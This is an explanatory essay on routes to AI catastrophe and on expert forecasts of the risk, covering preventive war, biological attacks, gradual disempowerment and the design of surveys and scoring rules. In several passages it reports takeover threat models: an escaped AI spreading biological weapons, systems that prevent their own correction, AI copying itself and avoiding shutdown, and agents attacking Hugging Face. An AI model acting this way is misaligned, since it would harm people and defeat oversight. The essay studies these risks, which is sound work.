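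Other critics would rather give countries less reason to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, partly by developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the calculation above, a government that expected to cope with its rival's success might put the harm from falling behind at 40 instead of 100. Even an attack with a 70% chance of success would then look worthwhile only if p exceeded about 71%.

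In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a country would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This seems plausible, because a country that already has AGI has a clearer idea of what it stands to lose, and better means of winning, than a country that is behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the months after the first AGI may be more dangerous than the race towards it. Experts haven't settled this question. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

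Rivalry can be dangerous even without a war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders who can't bear to lose the AI race might accept a greater than 10% chance of losing control of their AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

A war limited to data centres would do little more than set back AI. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, though the survivors might rebuild. Rapid industrial growth could make recovery less likely by increasing the number of warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear war would be even more destructive with a thousand times as many. The winner of a war could also use its AI to rule everyone else indefinitely.

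### Biological weapons

AI could increase biological risk by helping more people make a known pathogen, or by helping experts design a new one. If 1,000 groups wanted to cause a pandemic and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one could. If AI raised each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, that figure would rise to about 63%. If experts designed a new pathogen, existing vaccines and treatments might not work against it.

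Rapid progress would leave less time to prepare for either danger, and vaccines take longer to deliver than viruses take to spread. Governments could build some defences in advance, and Chan and colleagues suggest they fund better medical countermeasures now. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping advanced AI chips away from terrorists, protecting the most capable models from theft, and training models to refuse dangerous requests. They compare these refusals to the way companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. That screening is less useful against a new pathogen, so it would have to improve as the models did.

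However, biology might progress more slowly than software, because it may depend more on slow experiments. If so, a few months of explosive software progress might only modestly improve the ability to design pathogens. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress, because good simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as synthetic biology. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the data used to build it, and an attacker would still have to make the pathogen. Defenders could use the same simulations to prepare treatments before an attack.

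Even a pandemic far worse than any in history would probably leave survivors who could eventually rebuild, so most biological attacks wouldn't be existential catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an exception in which an AI that has escaped human control uses robots to spread biological weapons and then rebuilds the world's infrastructure for itself. The disease kills many people, but the disaster is permanent because the AI is in charge afterwards.

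### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without a coup, a war or an attack. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most work, companies and governments could prosper without most people and would have less reason to look after them.

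States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues note that this can make them less responsive to those citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might also become less responsive. Elections could continue, but ministers would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry out those laws.

Gradual loss of control can happen without any individual system being misaligned. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that refuses to automate its army may fall behind its neighbours. Each decision to hand over more work can be sensible even if hardly anyone wants the overall result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many contributors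 and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AI was in use, for example by making sure people could still meet their basic needs.

Growing wealth could hide people's loss of influence. Suppose people control 90% of an economy's resources and AI systems control the other 10%. Human resources grow by 2% a year and AI resources by 20%. After 20 years, people are almost 50% richer but control only about 26% of the total, and after 30 years only about 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford the basics.

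Gradual disempowerment could happen without a rapid takeoff, and Kulveit and colleagues present it as an alternative to scenarios in which AI suddenly takes over. The danger is mainly in a slow takeoff, or in the years after a fast one, because companies, courts and ministries need time to become dependent on AI. In a takeoff lasting only months, one of the other disasters would probably happen first. Faster progress would still make gradual disempowerment harder to stop. If AI resources in the example doubled every year, the human share would fall to about 24% in five years instead of twenty, perhaps with only one national election in that time. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that regulators would fall behind, and that AI could spread harmful ideas faster than societies learned to resist them.

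People might fight back long before that. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would limit it. He thinks they underestimate political opposition and depict a society that barely resists as it slides towards catastrophe. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs in five years might strike or vote for a ban today. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

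This is a strong objection to the idea of a quiet, uninterrupted decline. But resistance works best while companies and governments still need people. A drivers' strike can stop deliveries today but would achieve nothing once the lorries drove themselves. People would therefore have to resist early, when most might still be getting richer and companies would be spending some of their profits on lobbying for more automation. Jedlička also expects that resistance could lead to serious social conflict.

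Early on, a country could reverse course by taxing AI companies, sharing the income and reserving certain decisions for people. Reversing course later would be much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that turning the systems off would eventually mean giving up both people's livelihoods and the country's defences. Kulveit and colleagues regard the end state as effectively irreversible and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Even if people lived comfortably, they would consider it an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards what they value.

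### How the routes compare

The table includes the loss of control described in the previous section. Its last column assumes that the disaster has already happened.

| Route | Does it need misaligned AI? | Does it need a rapid takeoff? | Could humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control | Yes | No, but speed leaves less time to find and correct faults | Probably not, if the systems can prevent their own correction |
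| A small group seizes power | No, and obedient AI makes it easier | No, but speed could give the group AI that nobody else has | Usually, unless the regime rules the world and no longer needs people |
| War over a decisive lead | No, but fear of a rival's misaligned AI is one motive | No, but expecting one gives rivals a reason to strike early | Probably, unless arsenals have grown enormously or the winner rules permanently |
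| Biological attack | No | No, but speed could bring new threats before defences are ready | Probably, unless almost everyone dies |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No, and a slow takeoff gives it more time to develop | Yes at first, but less and less as people lose their leverage |

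## How much risk do forecasters attach to rapid AI progress?

No rapid AI takeoff has happened, so forecasters have to estimate its danger by judgement rather than from past cases. The most direct evidence of their views is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). When the panel began in 2025, it had more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public.

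Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates if it is rapid.

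Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

Most of the experts expect smaller disasters. Without assuming either scenario, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Choosing a lower threshold can therefore raise a forecast from a few per cent to above 50%. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* summarises a study of 272 experts in which more than a million deaths or $100 billion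 in losses counted as a *catastrophe*, a much lower threshold than the LEAP panel's.

The institute also asked about global catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The institute then calculated AI's share of each person's total risk. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Panellists disagreed partly about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some thought AI would be involved in almost any future catastrophe, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If AI helped to start a nuclear war, the two groups might classify it differently even if they agreed about what happened.

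### What the gap between the scenarios measures

The institute describes the risk in the rapid scenario as roughly five times the risk in the slow one, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio is 12.5 for 2030. Although the ratio is lower at the later dates, the difference in risk grows from about 0.9 percentage points by 2030 to 8 by 2100.

"Rapid" in this survey describes how capable AI is by 2030, not how long the takeoff lasts. AI could reach that level through years of steady improvement, with no intelligence explosion. The slow scenario still allows an intelligence explosion in 2045, and its 2% risk by 2100 includes that possibility. The two scenarios therefore differ in when very capable AI arrives as well as in how fast it develops.

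Even this combined difference may not cause the extra risk. Suppose reckless competition between AI companies leads to rapid progress and a 10% risk of catastrophe, while careful development leads to slow progress and a 2% risk. Suppose also that changing the speed in either case wouldn't change the risk. A forecaster who believed this would still answer 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, as the median expert did. The panellists' written reasons suggest that they do think speed is harmful, but we can't tell from their forecasts how much of the gap they attribute to it.

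In the rapid scenario, the experts seem to expect the risk to be highest early on but to continue for decades. Their median estimate rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, then by about 0.1 a year as it doubles from 5% in 2050 to 10% in 2100. If they thought nearly all the danger came from a short takeoff around 2030, the estimate should have stopped rising well before 2050. The yearly rates are approximate because the median expert for one date may not be the median expert for another.

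The survey counts only deaths, so its figures include disasters from which humanity would recover and leave out permanent disempowerment. Existential risk in the rapid scenario could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

The panel also forecast the spread of authoritarian government, one of the harms that a death toll doesn't measure. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which grades countries' political systems, currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Panellists who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

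These forecasts don't show how much rapid progress adds to the danger, because a forecaster who expects the number to stay at two might still see a fair chance that it reaches four. They also don't measure permanent loss of freedom, since a country that became authoritarian in 2038 might be a democracy again by 2050.

The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Rapid progress thus raises expected losses by about half, but multiplies the risk of a global catastrophe by five or more. The experts apparently think speed matters much more for extreme outcomes than for familiar ones.

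The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so none of these answers reflect that incident. The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts in the panel's early surveys to differences between people, and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

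### How likely is the rapid scenario?

To get from these conditional forecasts to an overall risk, a forecaster also needs the probability of each scenario. Leave out the panel's "moderate" scenario for simplicity, and suppose that rapid progress has a 20% chance. The risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If rapid progress has a 60% chance, the answer is 6.8%.

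The institute asked the LEAP panel what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. In 2025, it reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario.

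Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, she expects 80% of her colleagues to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% of them to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Another panellist might be certain that progress won't be rapid, but expect 24% of his colleagues to say it was. Both panellists would answer 24%, although the first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the second gives it none.

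Panellists may not have answered the question as written. The scenario descriptions made it three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster admitted that he had given a probability instead, and titotal suspects that many others did the same. If so, the 23% mixes answers to different questions, and they can't be separated.

The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as an expected share of the panel. It defended its choice to ask about the panel's future opinion, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panellists' votes and score the forecasts. It also said the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. Both points are reasonable, but the 23% still can't be used as a probability in the calculation above. titotal recommends asking people directly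 for the probability of each scenario, and adding a separate question that the institute can score.

The catastrophe forecasts in the ninth survey don't depend on this question, because panellists had to assume that one of the scenarios had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a survey in which the institute also asked panellists when they expect rapid progress.

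A commenter on titotal's post also argued that the slow scenario is already ambitious, because it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. If so, the gap between the catastrophe forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios may understate the difference in risk between rapid progress and hardly any. This objection applies more to robots than to software, since AI systems were already capable assistants to programmers by 2026.

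### What other groups think

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, according to its *FAQ* on methods. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 18.3%. In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

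Opinion may have changed only a little, even though the median doubled. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%. If slightly more of them had chosen 5%, the median would have been 5%. The disagreement among researchers is much larger than the change between surveys. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

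The AI Impacts question has no deadline and doesn't specify how fast AI progresses, so a researcher who answers 10% might expect the danger to come from an intelligence explosion in 2030 or from gradual disempowerment over two centuries.

A small survey by the news site Cybernews is more directly about rapid takeoff. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible, according to the Romanian technology site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. One person may use "plausible" for a 2% chance and another for 60%, so these answers can't be read as probabilities. About a quarter of the researchers also thought that self-improving AI already existed, so some were probably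 thinking of something much milder than an intelligence explosion.

People who work on preventing AI catastrophes give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the LEAP forecasts leave out. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, and another respondent was thinking mostly of disasters such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

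Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06). If dates and risks were unrelated, a random sample of 59 people would still show a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time.

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about automated AI research, though the interviews didn't produce probabilities. The most common concerns were concentrated power and progress that accelerated out of public view. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at leading AI companies.

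### Who answers these surveys

The summit's attendees already thought existential risks deserved their attention, so their median of 25% can't represent AI experts in general. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, then gave them essays by prominent members of the group to read before asking their opinion. An organiser accepted that the group was selected but doubted that the essays had much influence, partly because many attendees had thought about the questions beforehand.

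A public event on AI risk at Harvard is an even stronger example of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This was about three times the average in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The organisers had slightly reworded that survey's question and given people ranges to choose from, but the main reason for the difference was probably that worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

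Field and colleagues recruited seven of their 25 interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, and eight from conference workshops. The other ten came through personal recommendations and contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers looked for critics as well as supporters, but they would have missed most researchers who consider the idea too far-fetched to write about.

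AI Impacts surveyed a much broader sample. It sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 responses. Only about 10% of those invited replied, so worried researchers could be overrepresented here too. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Researchers at those companies know the most about how far AI research has been automated, though they also have money and careers at stake.

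### The 2022 tournament

Before LEAP, the largest comparison of experts and superforecasters on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It involved 169 people, who spent up to four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The organisers paid for accuracy where they could check it. For forecasts beyond 2030, they instead rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

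Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that the AI experts' median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, while the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Their medians for extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000, were 3% and 0.38%. Participants who worried about a fast takeoff argued that it would leave people few chances to correct a misaligned AI. Others replied that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from pursuing them.

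Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. This is a reason to trust the lower estimates if the same skill makes someone better at long-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether it does. Hadshar adds that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have predicted the answers well only because they know what their friends think.

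The superforecasters' record is mainly in predicting events up to two years ahead. The people most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions in the tournament, so what happens by 2030 may do little to show which side is right about 2100.

People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. In a related survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for percentages. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee thought that the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but a commenter replied that this doesn't show how much less. LEAP's 0.08% is therefore only a rough indication that experts consider a catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely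 if progress is slow.

### Comparing the figures

In 2023, the institute followed the tournament with a smaller project. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The table includes their final estimates.

| Respondents | Event | Condition | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related death of more than 10% of people within five years | Slow progress to 2030 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
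| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | Rapid progress to 2030 | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | None | 2050 | 62% |
| 59 people at the safety summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | None | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI-caused extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
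| AI researchers, 2023 | Same | None | None | 5% |
| 30 AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI-caused death of more than 10% of people within five years | None | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.35%; 5%; 12% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Same | None | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% |
| 23 AI experts, after the tournament | Human extinction | AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 6% |
| 78 superforecasters, after the tournament | Human extinction | AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% |
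| 11 concerned participants, 2023 | AI-caused extinction or collapse lasting a million years | None | 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Same | None | 2100 | 0.12% |

The tournament and LEAP used nearly the same definition of a global catastrophe, so their figures are the easiest to compare. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, which is more than LEAP's experts gave even in the rapid scenario. Good news is unlikely to be the only reason for the lower figure, because AI has advanced so much since 2022. The choice of experts probably matters more. About 42% of all the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI risk is common.

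In 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the risk was 5.6 times that of superforecasters. Among LEAP's experts, the median was higher under rapid progress than under slow progress by about the same factor. So readers who want to know how dangerous rapid progress is have to decide whose judgement to trust as well as which scenario to expect.

Comparing the same people's answers under different conditions avoids this problem. Among tournament participants who answered a follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%. (The follow-up question defined extinction a little differently.) Both groups thought AGI would make extinction several times more likely, although the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'. This comparison covers whether AGI arrives by 2070,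 but not how fast it would improve afterwards.

### What the sceptics and the worried disagreed about

Participants in the 2023 project had far more time to change their minds than respondents to an ordinary survey. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the concerned group's median risk estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to this modest convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

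The two groups gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far better than people at everything that matters, which is close to a disagreement about takeoff speed. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for such systems, and how well society would respond.

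The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their risk estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the gap in estimated risk by 2100 therefore comes from the sceptics expecting the same kinds of trouble to arrive centuries later.

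The strict definition of existential catastrophe also lowered the estimates. Apart from extinction, it covered only a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. It wouldn't count a permanent AI takeover that kept the economy growing and a few million people alive. When the institute asked instead about an event that killed more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

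Participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies or AI systems that harmfully sought power would appear.

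The disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and thought that more intelligent species had often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals.

Real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour could still persuade the sceptics, and the AI attacks of 2026 are closer to what they asked for than anything available in 2023. But even strong evidence might not raise their estimates much. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical sceptic who initially puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming development before 2030. His estimate rises to about 3.4% if the development happens and falls to about 0.4% if it doesn't. Such an event would be unusually informative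 by the project's standards, but his estimate would still be far below the concerned group's 20%.

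## Why are timelines and risk usually forecast separately?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on the LEAP panel when they expect AGI in the panel's eighth survey, which closed on 11 May 2026, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in the ninth, which opened eight days later. The eighth survey set a demanding standard for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if agreement is reached, expects it in 2047.

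Essay contests have split the subject in the same way. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. Entrants had to write about either the probability of AGI by January 2043 or the probability that losing control of AGI leads to an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. An earlier Future Fund contest used the same two questions and started from estimates of 20% and 15%. Multiplying these two figures does not give an overall risk, because the first concerns AGI by 2043 and the second assumes AGI by 2070.

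### Reasons for keeping them apart

Forecasters have much better data on AI's capabilities than on its dangers. They can extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI completes, but they have no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the 2022 forecasting tournament, points out that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where past data were clear, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. Timeline forecasts also need judgement, because no trend shows what length of task amounts to AGI, but risk forecasts depend on it almost from the start.

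Timeline forecasts can also be checked sooner than risk forecasts. In the eighth LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, so panellists will soon be able to check that forecast too.

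The 2022 tournament has already produced some results of this kind, including on how well language models would do on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models achieved, while the superforecasters gave only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Their overall records therefore don't show whether the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is a better estimate than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

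The two forecasts require different knowledge as well. Someone who understands chips, algorithms and investment may be good at predicting when AI will automate research. Estimating the danger also requires some knowledge of alignment, armies, epidemics and governments, and few people know about all of these. If organisers ask about timelines and risk separately, they can consult different people on each.

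A conditional risk estimate is also useful to people who disagree about dates. Someone who thinks AGI by 2070 is 30% likely and someone who thinks it 90% likely can both use the Future Fund's 15%, which implies a risk of 4.5% for the first and 13.5% for the second. An unconditional estimate of 6% would be less useful to them, because it could come from a forecaster who thinks AGI is 40% likely and has a 15% chance of being dangerous if it arrives, or from one who is certain of AGI and thinks that chance is 6%. The first forecaster might change her estimate after a breakthrough in AI capabilities, while the second would care more about progress in safety.

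Finally, people who don't believe in the risk may still want the timeline. An education ministry deciding what to teach ten-year-olds needs to know when AI might do most office work, whether or not its officials think AI could cause human extinction. In the eighth LEAP survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Many of them would probably ignore a timeline that came with a prediction of catastrophe.

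### Scoring forecasts of extinction

Forecasting competitions usually reward people for being right, but nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if humanity goes extinct by 2040, and Maya thinks this is 20% likely. She would pay up to $20 for a $100 ticket on an election result she thought equally likely. She shouldn't pay anything for the extinction ticket, because she couldn't collect the money if she were right. She should even be glad to sell such tickets for a dollar each, since she would never have to pay out. Other traders are in the same position, so the price would stay near zero whatever they believed.

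Scores have the same flaw. Many tournaments use the Brier score, a penalty that can be calculated as twice the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose Maya thinks an ordinary event is 20% likely. If she says so, her penalty is 1.28 if it happens and 0.08 if it doesn't, so on average she expects

0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32

If she says 0% instead, her expected score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, which is worse, so she does best by being honest. If the question is about extinction, the organisers can score her only if it doesn't happen. She would then score 0.08 for her honest answer, or a perfect 0 for saying 0%.

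*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic score, which is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, forecasters who gave it a 0.01% chance and a 0.1% chance get almost the same Brier penalty, but their logarithmic scores are about −9.2 and −6.9. This helps with disasters that leave survivors but not with extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the larger penalty.

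Astral Codex Ten doubts that this problem explains the low estimates in the 2022 tournament. Most of the prize money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller events, and people had little to gain from lowering an estimate by a fraction of a per cent. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts', because it is about 1.03 times as likely on the first as on the second (0.9962 divided by 0.97).

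Maya can still make a real bet if the other side pays first. Suppose Tom thinks extinction by 2040 is only 1% likely. He gives her $90 now, and she promises to pay him $100 in 2040 if humanity survives. Ignoring ordinary interest, Maya expects to repay $80 on average and Tom expects to receive $99, so both think they have a good deal. But Maya benefits only if she spends the money, because if she keeps the $90 and the world survives, she'll have to find another $10.

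This bet is effectively a loan, and the most Maya could promise to repay depends on how likely she thinks an existential catastrophe is. If she thinks the probability is 20%, she could promise up to $112.50, and at 50% she could promise up to $180.

### Reciprocal scoring

Another solution is to reward forecasters for predicting one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Organisers can pay the prizes within days, even if the question is about 2100.

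This encourages accuracy only if people expect the other group to be accurate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. A lazy forecaster says zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful work suggests 500 million. They would win with any of these answers if all three gave it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too in order to win.

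In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on ten short-term questions, including COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first could win money for matching the real outcomes, the second could win money for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also included people's stated uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching real outcomes did slightly better.

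Forecasters can win under this method even if they all make the same mistake. Suppose everyone privately thinks extinction is 20% likely but expects the others to say 1%. If they all say 1%, they all win, and nobody learns that the others also thought 20%. The method also gives people a reason to ignore evidence they think the other group hasn't seen. Large groups reduce that problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only about a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But a larger group won't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that groups can agree and still be wrong.

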